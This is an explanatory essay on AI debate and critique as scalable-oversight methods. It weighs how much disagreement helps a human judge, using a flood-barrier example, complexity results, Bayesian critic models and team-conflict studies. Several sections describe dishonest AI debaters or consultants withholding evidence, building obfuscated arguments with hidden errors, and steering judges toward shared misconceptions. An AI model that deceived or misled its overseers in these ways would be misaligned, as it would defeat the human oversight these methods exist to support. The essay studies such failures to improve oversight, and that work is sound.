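# How much disagreement between AI critics helps a human judge reach the truth

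## What AI debate and critique ask of a human judge

AI debate and AI critique are two methods for helping a person decide whether an AI system's answer is correct. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. In critique, an AI system points out flaws in a proposed answer and the judge decides whether the flaws are real. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained models to write critiques. Both methods deliberately expose the judge to disagreement. It is still an open question how much disagreement, and what kind, a judge can use.

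Judges need such help because of how developers train AI systems. People rate or compare a system's answers, and training pushes the system toward answers that people rate highly. This works while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Irving and colleagues point out that some tasks are too hard for a person to perform but easy to judge, such as a robot's backflip, while other tasks produce answers with flaws too subtle for an unaided person to notice. Saunders and colleagues warn that if raters miss such flaws, a system may learn to produce answers that look right and exploit the raters' biases. An ordinary user faces a simpler version of the same problem when deciding whether to act on an answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Julian Michael, a computer scientist at New York University, asked how anyone can supervise a task that they cannot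 do.

Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites an older definition focused on the limits of human attention and a newer one focused on how the system may be better than its supervisor at most of the relevant skills. The paper also notes that there is no documented case of a leading AI lab using such a protocol in production, so what we know about debate comes from experiments.

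### One disputed claim, three protocols

Suppose a city official has a 600-page engineering report on the city's flood barrier. The barrier stands 3.9 metres above the river's normal level, and the council wants to know whether raising it by half a metre would keep out a once-in-a-century flood. The official asks an AI system, which answers yes, because the report gives the peak of such a flood as 4.1 metres and the raised barrier would stand at 4.4. The report does contain that figure, but it is based on river records that end in 1998. Annex F, about 500 pages later, uses records up to 2024 and gives a peak of 4.6 metres, so the correct answer is no. The official has one afternoon, no training in hydrology and no particular reason to open Annex F.

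Under consultancy, she talks to a single AI system. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this protocol as a baseline for debate. The consultant defends one of two possible answers, the correct one half the time, and the judge may question it. Suppose it is assigned "yes" and the official asks how the engineers arrived at 4.1 metres. The consultant describes the method accurately, quotes the table and leaves out the annex. To find out more, she would have to ask whether the report contains any other estimate, which occurs mostly to people who already suspect that it does.

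This is a harsh baseline, since a normal assistant does not argue for the wrong answer half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), which studies large language models (LLMs) in both roles, therefore adds "open consultancy", in which the consultant argues for the answer it would have given anyway. That is close to everyday use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy.

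In debate, a second AI system with the same access to the report argues for "no". Under the original rules, both systems see the question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. The judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information, so one wins and the other loses. Here the "yes" debater opens with the 4.1-metre figure, and the "no" debater opens with the 4.6 metres in Annex F. The "yes" debater replies that 4.6 includes a half-metre safety margin, so the real estimate is 4.1. The "no" debater then quotes the sentence where the engineers explain that they add the margin on top of the 4.6. The official now has to check only that sentence rather than 600 pages.

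The format differs between experiments. Michael and colleagues have the judge write down a probability for each answer before anyone argues. The debaters then write opening statements without seeing each other's, and continue in turns until the judge stops them. Each turn can be up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verbatim quotations that the software marks as genuine. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, set the length at three rounds of 150 words per debater, and also run a version in which the judge can comment or ask questions after each round. Both teams give a lone consultant twice the space of a single debater, so that the judge has a similar amount to read. Without verified quotations, the official could not tell a real sentence in Annex F from an invented one, and would have to decide based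 on which system she trusted.

With a single critic, the official sees the original answer with comments on parts of it, and nobody argues for a rival answer. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, built a critic for computer code that quotes a passage and writes underneath what is wrong with it. In the flood case it would quote "4.1 metres" and note that Annex F gives a higher figure from newer records. Critics also differ in whether they may approve an answer, and the official must know which kind she has to interpret an objection. Saunders and colleagues force their model to produce a critique even when the answer is perfect, and use a separate score to estimate whether the answer has flaws at all. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the critic agree or disagree, while the system that proposed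 the answer argues for it.

Debate depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues state as their central claim. This requires the opponent to have a reason to expose errors and the judge to be able to recognise the better argument.

The rules can help give the opponent a reason to object, because a debater wins only if the other side loses, and a developer can train a critic to find flaws. Even so, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) lists as a limitation of simple debate the assumption that both debaters will really oppose each other. It is harder to ensure that the judge can evaluate the arguments. The official can understand a sentence about a safety margin, but if the dispute turned on which statistical distribution suits extreme floods, she might have only the debaters' tone to judge by. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution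 for Scalable Oversight* (2026) raises this worry and adds that a debate may grow too long to follow. Critique relies on the slightly weaker assumption that checking a flaw is easier than finding it. Khan and colleagues note that this assumption can fail too, and that the judge may then need a critique of the critique, which is close to a debate.

### Five quantities of disagreement

"More disagreement" could mean at least five things to the official, and an experiment that changes one of them may leave the others alone.

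| Quantity | Little disagreement | Much disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an opposing voice exists | One consultant defends "yes" | A second system argues "no" |
| How many voices there are | Two systems give a view | Six systems give a view |
| How evenly they divide | Five say "yes", one says "no" | Three say "yes", three say "no" |
| How much of the answer they dispute | Only the 4.1-metre figure | The figure, the pumps, the cost and the wording |
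| For how many rounds | One statement each | Ten exchanges about the safety margin |

Comparisons of debate with consultancy mainly test the effect of adding an opposing side. The number of systems and how they split are separate variables. Six systems that split five to one give the official a very different picture from six that split evenly, and the lone dissenter may be the only one that took Annex F into account. The number of judges is another variable. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had groups of three to seven judges assess debates with only two sides.

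The designers of a debate or critique system partly decide how much of an answer is disputed. McAleese and colleagues select among candidate critiques with a score that adds a bonus for each highlighted passage, so a larger bonus yields a longer list of complaints. Irving and colleagues instead want debate to narrow to the most contested point, and they consider one demonstrated flaw in the opponent's argument enough to win. A judge who receives eleven comments, ten of them about rounding and phrasing, has seen a lot of disagreement but may be no closer to the truth.

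Experimenters set the number of rounds in advance or leave it to the judge. In the flood debate, the opening statements bring out the 4.6-metre figure and the next exchange settles the margin, so a tenth exchange would probably add little. Irving and colleagues suggest checking a debate by asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. If every new statement still reverses that opinion at the end, the debate is not working.

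### Disagreement of different kinds

Disagreement is assigned when a person or system is told to oppose, and genuine when the parties reached different conclusions. Most debate experiments assign the sides, but in the original proposal, by Irving and colleagues, both debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Kenton and colleagues also test a mixture called "open debate", where one debater defends the answer that the same model gives when working alone and the other must take the opposite side. With AI systems, "genuine" need only mean that the system reached the other answer without being told to.

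What the official can infer from an objection depends on whether the critic was free to agree. If the rules guarantee an opponent, she learns nothing from the objection itself and can learn only from the arguments behind it. If the critic could have agreed, its objection is some evidence, and how much depends on the critic's past record. She may then be tempted to count the objection as a vote and not read the annex. Elasky and colleagues similarly distinguish a judge who treats a critic's stance as a claim to verify from one who treats it as testimony.

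Psychologists have studied the same contrast in people. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) compared three-person groups whose members really preferred different options with groups that used a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the favoured option. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of the devil's advocate role, which differed in whether the others knew what the advocate really thought. In *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Charlan Nemeth told Schlitz that a devil's advocate and a sincere dissenter may give identical information, but that meeting someone who believes otherwise makes people think again. This may not carry over to a judge reading a transcript by two AI systems.

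Disagreement can also concern the task or the person. *The paradox of intragroup conflict* (de Wit, 2013) defines task conflict as disagreement among group members about the content and outcomes of their work, relationship conflict as disagreement about interpersonal matters such as personality or values, and process conflict as disagreement about who does what. A debater who says "Annex F uses newer records" is disagreeing about the task, while one who says "My opponent is careless or dishonest" is attacking the other side. Two AI systems have no friendship to damage, but a debater can still insult the judge by saying, for example, that only someone who had not read the report would believe the 4.1.

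### What counts as a good result

The simplest outcome is accuracy, the share of questions the judge answers correctly, but it means little without a comparison. Kenton and colleagues compare judges who see a debate with judges who answer alone, while Carro and colleagues ask each judge for an answer before and after the debate.

Calibration is the match between a judge's confidence and the judge's record. If the official says "80% sure" on twenty occasions, she is well calibrated if she is right on about sixteen of them and overconfident if she is right on twelve. Michael and colleagues measure this with the expected calibration error, which sorts judgments into bands of confidence ten points wide and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. They also reward candour, by scoring each judge as

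score = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge finally gives to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Leaving the length penalty aside, an official who is really 80% sure can expect about −0.72 if she reports 80%, and about −1.34 if she reports 99%, because the rare confident mistake costs so much.

Accuracy also counts two kinds of error alike, though their consequences differ. If the official accepts the wrong answer, the council builds a barrier that is too low, whereas if she rejects a right one, it loses time and perhaps pays for a second study. If ninety of a hundred AI answers are correct, a judge who accepts them all is 90% accurate but catches none of the ten wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues therefore use macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well the judge identifies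 incorrect ones. The judge who accepts everything would score about 0.47 out of 1. They add that in training, accepting a wrong answer does more harm, since it teaches the system that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

Polarization requires at least two judges. Suppose one official gives "yes" a 60% chance before the flood debate and a colleague gives it 40%. They read the same transcript and finish at 80% and 20%, each having found support for an existing view. Their accuracy is unchanged, because exactly one of them is right both before and after the debate. A study that reports only accuracy would miss the change. To detect it, the study would also need a record of what each judge believed beforehand.

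### Teams and outside judges

Much of the research on how the level of disagreement affects decisions is about people at work rather than AI. Jehn (1995), in *A Multimethod Examination of the Benefits and Detriments of Intragroup Conflict*, studied 105 work groups and management teams to find out whether conflict can help, and a large literature followed. Its central question is close to the official's, since a team also hopes that an objection will expose a mistake before the decision is final. Some of the proposed mechanisms could also apply to her. For example, De Dreu and Weingart (2003), in *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction*, describe the idea that a little conflict stimulates thinking while intense conflict overloads it, and someone reading a debate can be overloaded as easily as someone taking part in it.

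The comparison with teams is imperfect in other ways too. Team members both argue and decide. A member who has defended the 4.1-metre figure in a meeting has something to lose by giving it up, and de Wit attributes part of the harm of task conflict to people's tendency to hear a challenge to their view as a judgment on their competence. Members must also keep working together, which is why team studies measure trust and satisfaction as well as performance. The judge of a debate is not a party to the dispute and has no working relationship with the debaters to protect, so those harms should mostly disappear. One benefit should too, because team members can learn from each other and change sides, whereas under Irving and colleagues' rules a debater that abandons its argument loses.

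The measurements differ too. In the usual team questionnaire, as De Dreu and Weingart describe it, members report how often people disagree about the work and how much friction there is in the group. Their answers give an overall impression of conflict but do not distinguish one stubborn dissenter from an even split, or a long quarrel over one figure from a short one over everything.

A courtroom is in some ways the closer comparison, since advocates there argue assigned sides before a judge or jury with no expertise in the subject. Irving and colleagues and Michael and colleagues both make this comparison. Even there, a judge can be more or less independent. If the official has already told the council that the raised barrier will be high enough, the debater who argues "no" is disagreeing with her as well as with the other debater.

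## What theory predicts when disagreement grows

The formal case for debate relies on some claims being much quicker to prove than their negations. The "no" debater in the flood dispute can prove that the report contains a higher estimate by quoting one sentence from Annex F. A consultant who wants to prove that it contains no higher estimate would have to show the official all 600 pages. Debate lets the official test that claim without reading the whole report, because an opponent who knows of a higher estimate has every reason to quote it. Irving and colleagues developed this idea into a theory in which more rounds of argument let a judge settle harder questions. Most later theoretical work is about when this fails.

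### Why one line of argument can be enough

Irving and colleagues explain the idea with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The full case for either place is a tree of points and counterpoints too large for anyone to read, and this exchange follows a single branch. If both debaters always make their strongest move, the side that wins on that branch would also win on the whole tree. The debate should stop when a debater sees no way to change the judge's mind again, not when the judge first feels sure, because the judge may have felt sure of Bali when Bob proposed it and then of Alaska when Alice mentioned the passport.

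The formal model replaces the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power. Which questions H can decide depends on how many statements it hears.

| Statements the judge hears | What the judge decides | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P |
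| One by Alice | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| One by Alice and a reply by Bob | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

Here q is the question, "∃x" means that Alice can find some statement x, and "∀y" means that x holds up whatever Bob replies. With a single honest adviser, the judge can solve problems only up to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once someone supplies them. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time, including perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

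Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a dispute between two debaters, Alice and Bob. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, one more than the true number. The judge asks her how many of them are below 500,000. Any answer makes her wrong about the lower half or the upper half, and Bob points to a half where she is wrong. The judge then asks her to split that half, and so on. After about twenty splits, they disagree about a single number, so the judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime. If Alice had given the true count, she could have answered every question correctly, and Bob could not have won.

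In this theory, having an opposing debater matters a great deal, and so does the number of rounds, up to the number the question requires. Adding more debaters matters much less, since two are enough for every problem in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues consider using a fresh pair of agents for each exchange, so that no agent has to defend an earlier agent's mistake. But the judge would then have to decide who won each exchange, which may be much harder than deciding who won the debate, just as a beginner can score a finished game of Go but cannot tell which moves were mistakes.

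"AI Safety via Debate" calls this theory an analogy because it assumes perfect play. The paper also reports a small test with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only four or six pixels. Two debaters who saw the whole image took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. With randomly chosen pixels, the classifier was right 48.2% of the time on four pixels and 59.4% on six. When the debaters chose, it was right 85.2% and 88.9% of the time. Having debaters choose the pixels therefore raised accuracy by 37 points at four pixels, while lengthening the debate from four pixels to six added less than four points. In these debates, the dishonest debater had to name a digit at the start. When it could change its answer during the debate, the honest debater won only 59.7% of the time with four pixels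 and 74.4% with six.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob can point to the half that Alice miscounted only if he can count the primes himself, and the original theorem assumes he has the computing power to do so. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest side always succeeds with a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest side that uses exponentially many. The protocols also cover AI systems that behave partly at random. In the original scheme, a liar who simulates a random process can choose the noise so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely.

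An AI system may reach its answer by a fairly short chain of reasoning whose steps only another AI system can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the same argument, spelled out in steps a person can check, may be too long for any system to write down. The debaters therefore have to break the claim into smaller and smaller claims, following a single path down to one a person can judge, and a dishonest debater can exploit this process.

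In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* on debates they had run with human debaters and judges. They had fixed several weaknesses in the rules, but a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument and had no fix for it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates the problem with a debate in which Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is not. She divides the possible divisors, up to the number's square root, into a hundred ranges and claims of each range that it contains no divisor. Both debaters can use fast tests to learn that the number is not prime, so they know that at least one of her hundred claims is false. To find out which, her opponent, Bob, would have to factor the number, and no publicly known method can do that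 in a reasonable time for large enough numbers. Bob knows that Alice is wrong but cannot reliably win, because he has to name a false claim and a random guess may succeed only one time in a hundred.

The judge could let Bob win just for saying that there is an error somewhere. But Bob could say the same about any long argument, including a correct one, so no honest debater could win with a long argument. Alice also gains from giving Bob more to dispute, because the error would be harder to find among a thousand ranges than among a hundred.

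In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, now gives a probability that each part is true instead of having to pick out the false one. In the prime example, he can give the claim about each range a 99% probability. Those estimates imply that about one of the hundred claims is false, which is enough to deny Alice her conclusion. Alice could do better only by showing that one of his estimates is wrong, and she does not know where the divisor is either. If she tries to obfuscate again in the next round, the proof limits Bob's error to 1/q², where q is the number of parts. With a hundred parts that is one in ten thousand, so a hundred such errors add up to only 1%.

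Honest arguments with the same structure can also be hurt, because the guarantee needs a stability assumption, roughly that small changes in the probabilities of the parts do not overturn the conclusion. Suppose a correct argument has a hundred independent steps, all of which must hold. If an estimator gives each step 99% instead of 100%, the chance that they all hold drops to 37%. An honest debater may therefore need an argument with some redundancy. It is unclear how many of the arguments people care about have that property.

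### How much the judge has to read

Even when the opponent can find the flaw, the judge still has to read about it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect, in the question and the transcript together, to decide a debate correctly. Text that the judge doesn't inspect isn't counted, so the debaters may write as much as they like.

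Their main technique is cross-examination. They treat the calculation behind an answer as a circuit of simple gates, each of which computes one bit from two earlier bits. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, Alice's claimed output and the two inputs, and checks them against the rule for the gate. For a circuit of s gates the cost is at most

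log₂(s) + 3 bits.

That comes to about 23 bits for a million gates and about 33 for a billion, so the judge needs ten more bits for a calculation a thousand times longer.

In an alternative protocol, the debaters start from the final result and trace back through the circuit one gate at a time, and the judge reads every step. The transcript is much shorter, but the judge may have to read more. If the million gates lie in a thousand layers, the judge reads about a thousand bits, compared with 23 under cross-examination. The length of a debate is therefore a poor measure of the judge's workload, because the judge needs to read little of a long statement if an opponent says exactly where to look.

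Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this holds generally. For every problem that debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, no protocol can do better. They also show that a judge who reads at most ℓ bits needs no more than 2^ℓ rounds, because the debaters can skip any round that the judge would never look at. For ten bits the limit is 1,024 rounds, which is far too high to guide a designer, but it does mean that in this model extra rounds eventually stop helping.

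The result assumes that the judge never misreads anything and that every bit is equally easy to check. A sentence about the safety margin and one about the choice of statistical distribution would each count as one lookup for the official, though she can judge only the first.

### When the judge is wrong

Theorists usually represent the judge as an oracle, a black box that returns an answer to each query. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) does this too, and aims to solve many kinds of problem with few queries. Real judges are sometimes wrong. Irving and colleagues infer from the PSPACE argument that there must be some level of judging ability above which only the debaters' ability limits debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found such a threshold in tests with AI judges. But the kind of mistakes the judge makes also matters a lot.

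Random mistakes are fairly easy to reduce by adding judges. If each of three judges is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. But if all three make the same mistakes because they share a misconception about floods, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time. Debaters who train against such judges may learn to steer disputes toward the misconception, and some experiments suggest that they do. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute therefore treat systematic human error as a weak point of debate, including in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer could argue that a system trained by debate is safe.

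Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue more generally in *AI alignment is a human problem* that researchers have hardly examined the human judgments on which AI training depends. They name five bottlenecks: biased and context-sensitive judgment, contested values, limited attention, limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and limited expertise for checking answers. Several of these would push many judges in the same direction. A tired judge may err at random, but judges without training in hydrology will probably make the same mistakes as each other.

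One possible repair is to assume less about the judge. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, the institute assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones. Alice tries to establish a claim and Bob tries to defeat it. Bob may choose a rule that marks up to a fraction ε of the questions as unreliable, and whenever the debate reaches one of them, he answers it instead of the human. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any such set of errors.

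If there are a thousand possible questions and ε is 1%, Bob can mark ten. If Alice's whole case depends on the judge's reading of one sentence about a safety margin, Bob marks that question and she loses, even if the judge would have read it correctly. If she has a dozen separate ways to establish the point, she can still win. This need for several separate arguments is in tension with the appeal of debate, which is that it narrows a large dispute to one small point. A reader of the post gave the extreme example of a debate about whether a particular computer program ever stops. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers bear on that program, so Bob could mark every one that does.

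The fraction ε also depends on which questions are counted. People may be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters may lead them to the strange questions that make up most of that 1%. Another reader asked how to measure ε without correct answers to compare with. The reply was that developers can get some information by paying for larger and more expert teams of judges, or can raise ε until the protocol stops being useful and then lower it a little. The second method chooses ε to keep the protocol useful, and that value may not be safe.

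A few theorists have dropped the opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses interactive proofs, in which a single prover answers a verifier's questions. The method applies to robust calculations, meaning those whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. A judge who asks the right questions can do without disagreement, at least on problems of this kind.

### Informants with something to gain

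Before anyone proposed AI debate, economists studied much the same problem among lobbyists, litigants and salespeople. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed informants who can withhold facts but not invent them. An AI debater that may use only verified quotations is in roughly the same position.

A sophisticated decision maker does not need competing informants in their model. She knows what the informant wants and what it knows about, and she assumes the worst about anything it leaves out. If a consultant arguing for "yes" leaves out the most recent flood estimate, she concludes that the estimate is bad for "yes". Consultants with good estimates therefore show them, and consultants with bad estimates gain nothing by withholding them. But she must know that a more recent estimate might exist. The official in the flood example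 does not know this, so competition can help her. It helps only if, whenever she is about to make the wrong decision, some informant prefers the right one and has the facts to show it. A single system that benefits from "no" might meet this condition, even though ten systems that all benefit from "yes" would not.

Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole asked in *Advocates* (1999) who will find the facts. Suppose one investigator looks for evidence on both sides and is paid according to the decision. Evidence for raising the barrier leads the council to raise it, and evidence against leads the council to choose something else. If the investigator finds both, they cancel out and the council does nothing, just as if the investigator had found nothing. An investigator who has found one piece of evidence therefore has little reason to look for the other. Two advocates, each paid if their side wins,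 do not have this conflict, so hiring them can cost less than hiring one neutral investigator to look into both sides.

This argument about search is probably the best theoretical case for assigned disagreement. An advocate has a reason to open Annex F, but also a reason to keep quiet about anything there that hurts its own side, which the other advocate must then find. Researchers have not settled how well these ideas carry over to AI systems, and the UK institute AISI lists the connection between theories of information revelation and debate among its open research problems.

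### What an objection is worth

Sometimes the official will not have time to check an objection. If she knows the critic's record, she can still use Bayes' rule to work out how much weight to give the fact that the critic objected.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 answers are wrong, and that a critic objects to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. It will object to 24 of the 30 wrong answers and 14 of the 70 right ones. Of those 38 objections 24 are deserved, so one objection raises the probability of an error from 30% to 63%. If two independent critics with the same record both object, they do so to 19.2 wrong answers and 2.8 right ones, and the probability is 87%. If one objects and the other approves, the probability is back at 30%. In terms of odds,

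odds of an error = (3/7) × 4^(a − b),

where a is the number of critics who object and b the number who approve. Only the difference between the two counts. Six critics who split three to three leave the official where she started, and six who split five to one tell her as much as four who all object. A panel can thus contain a lot of disagreement and carry no information in its votes, though its members' reasons may still be worth reading.

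Opposing verdicts cancel out only if the critics make both kinds of error equally often. Suppose a critic instead objects to 80% of wrong answers and half of right ones. One objection from it raises the probability that the answer is wrong only to 41%. If two such critics disagree, the probability falls to about 22%, because approval from a critic that objects so often is stronger evidence than an objection.

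If a critic always objects, 30 of the 100 objections are deserved and 70 are not, so the probability that an answer is wrong stays at 30% after an objection. Only the content of the objection can help the official, as with debaters whose sides are assigned.

All of this assumes that the critics err independently, which AI systems may well not do. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which examines language models as judges, notes that these models share training data, model families and later training, so their errors should not be expected to be independent. Critics built from the same models would presumably have the same problem. Suppose half the time the second critic repeats the first, and otherwise it judges independently. Two objections then give 72% instead of 87%. If the second critic always repeats the first, two objections give 63%, the same as one objection.

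Adding critics may not fix this. Suppose each critic still objects to 20% of right answers, but half of those objections come from a mistake that every critic shares, so they all object together to 10% of right answers. However many critics object, the probability that the answer is wrong can never exceed 77%, which is lower than it would be after objections from two independent critics. An official who applied the formula for independent critics to six objections would be more than 99.9% sure that the answer was wrong. Debates over evidence have the same problem. *automated alignment is harder than you think* says one reason debate may not work for open-ended research is that it has no good way to combine correlated pieces of evidence.

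### When one more critic makes things worse

So far, an extra critic has at worst been useless. But it can do harm if the official must check the objections and has limited time or patience. A small model shows under what conditions the benefit of disagreement would rise and then fall, a pattern researchers call an inverted U.

Take an answer with one flaw in it. Each of n critics submits an objection, and each has a chance h of having found the real flaw. The official manages to verify a real objection with probability q(n), which may fall as the pile grows. If all these chances are independent, she catches the flaw with probability

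1 − (1 − h·q(n))ⁿ.

Suppose h is 0.5 and the judge verifies every real objection when there are no more than two. With more than two, the result depends on how quickly her checking gets worse.

| Chance of verifying a real objection, for n above 2 | 1 critic | 2 critics | 3 critics | 4 critics | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √(2/n) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.83 | near 1 |
| 2/n | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
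| (2/n)² | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.41 | near 0 |

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured q(n) for an official with a flood report, but each row describes a different kind of reader. In the top row, each objection gets less attention as more arrive, but her total checking still grows, so adding critics never leaves her worse off. In the middle row, she has time to check two objections properly and spreads that time over however many there are. Her results follow a shallow inverted U as critics are added, and even a hundred critics leave her better off than one. In the bottom row, her total checking shrinks as objections arrive, so that with four she does only as much as she would for one. This is the only row where four critics are worse than one, and it might describe someone who loses track of the argument or starts skimming after the third minor objection.

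A sharp inverted U therefore requires a judge whose checking gets worse faster than the objections accumulate, not just a busy one. An experimenter could test whether people behave this way by counting how many objections a judge verifies as the list grows.

If the critics share blind spots, so that they all find the flaw or all miss it, the middle row becomes 0.50, 0.50, 0.48 and 0.47. The second critic adds nothing and each later one does slight harm, so the best number is one. The model also leaves out the harm from false objections that the official wrongly accepts, which would be another reason against a long list.

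Much depends on who selects the best objection. If four independent critics searched for the flaw and something reliably passed on only the best objection, the official would have one thing to check and would catch the flaw 94% of the time. Cross-examination tries to get this effect by making the opponent choose a single gate and lose if the choice is bad. When the official gets a list of comments from several critics, she has to choose among them herself.

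## Studies of work teams: is moderate conflict best?

Researchers were looking for the best amount of disagreement in work teams long before anyone proposed AI debate. Their inverted-U hypothesis is that a team with too little disagreement overlooks mistakes, a team with too much gets nothing done, and teams in between perform best. A few surveys have found such a curve, mostly for creativity and innovation. Researchers have much more often tested only whether teams with more conflict do better or worse, and on average those teams do slightly worse. Neither group of studies gives much reason to think there is one best level of disagreement, for a team or for a judge.

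### How researchers measure conflict in a team

The questionnaires in these studies usually have a five- or seven-point scale, and the researchers average the members' answers into one score per team. They then compare the scores of many teams with a measure of performance, which may come from the team's leader, an outside rater, company accounts or the members themselves.

A team's average conflict score can hide a lone dissenter. Suppose four engineers wrote the flood report. If each rates their disagreement at 2 out of 5, the team scores 2. The team also scores 2 if three of them answer 1 and the fourth, who thinks the others are ignoring the newer river records, answers 5. The fourth engineer might save the council from a mistake, but nobody could tell from the score that the team had a dissenter. Yuan, Yin and Sun's *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* (2026) is the largest meta-analysis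 of this research (a study that pools the results of earlier studies). It found no clear effect of how far members agree about the level of task conflict.

In the 1995 study of work groups, Jehn thought task conflict could help because people who disagree bring out information and examine each other's ideas more critically. She expected this when a group faces a problem with no obvious solution and needs several ideas to compare, but not on an assembly line, where everybody knows what to do and debate wastes time. According to de Wit, Jehn did find that task conflict harmed members' satisfaction and their wish to stay in the group more when the work was routine.

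Other researchers stressed the harms of conflict. Arguments take attention away from the work, and de Wit describes a concern that overloaded people fall back on narrow, black-and-white thinking. If the benefits appear at low levels of conflict but the harms then grow faster than the benefits, performance should rise with conflict and then fall.

### Three studies that found a curve

Carsten De Dreu reported in 2006 that teams with moderate task conflict were more innovative than teams with very little or a great deal. People who say that moderate conflict is best are most often referring to this result.

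Farh, Lee and Farh studied 71 information technology project teams in greater China for *Task conflict and team creativity* (2010) and found that teams with moderate task conflict were the most creative. This pattern was strongest early in a project, and task conflict had no relation to creativity in later phases. Perhaps an objection can change a team's work more easily at the start, when the team is still choosing between ideas, than near the end, when it has a plan to carry out.

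In a 2011 paper, Shaw and colleagues reported on work teams in Taiwan and Indonesia. Among teams with little relationship conflict, performance followed an inverted U, peaking at a moderate level of task conflict. Among teams with a lot of relationship conflict, performance fell as task conflict rose. If that holds generally, the best level of task conflict depends on how well the members get on, even for teams that do the same work.

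Two of the three studies measured new ideas, whereas the official has to decide whether the answer she has been given about the flood barrier is right. The level of argument that helps people come up with ideas may not be the level that helps them judge accurately.

### Does the curve really turn down?

Researchers usually test for an inverted U with a quadratic regression. They fit the equation

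y = a + bx + cx²,

where x is the amount of conflict and y is the outcome, and conclude that there is an inverted U if c is negative and statistically significant. The fitted curve peaks at x = −b/(2c).

The behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn considers this test invalid because it can find a U-shape where none exists (*Two-lines*, 2017). As an invented example, suppose that teams at five levels of conflict have the following innovation scores.

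| Level of conflict | Innovation score | Value on the fitted quadratic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 5.3 |

Innovation rises with each level of conflict, but by less each time. The fitted curve follows the scores closely, but it peaks a little above level 4 and then falls. A researcher who looked only at the fit would have no reason to doubt the peak, and might advise managers to keep conflict below level 4.

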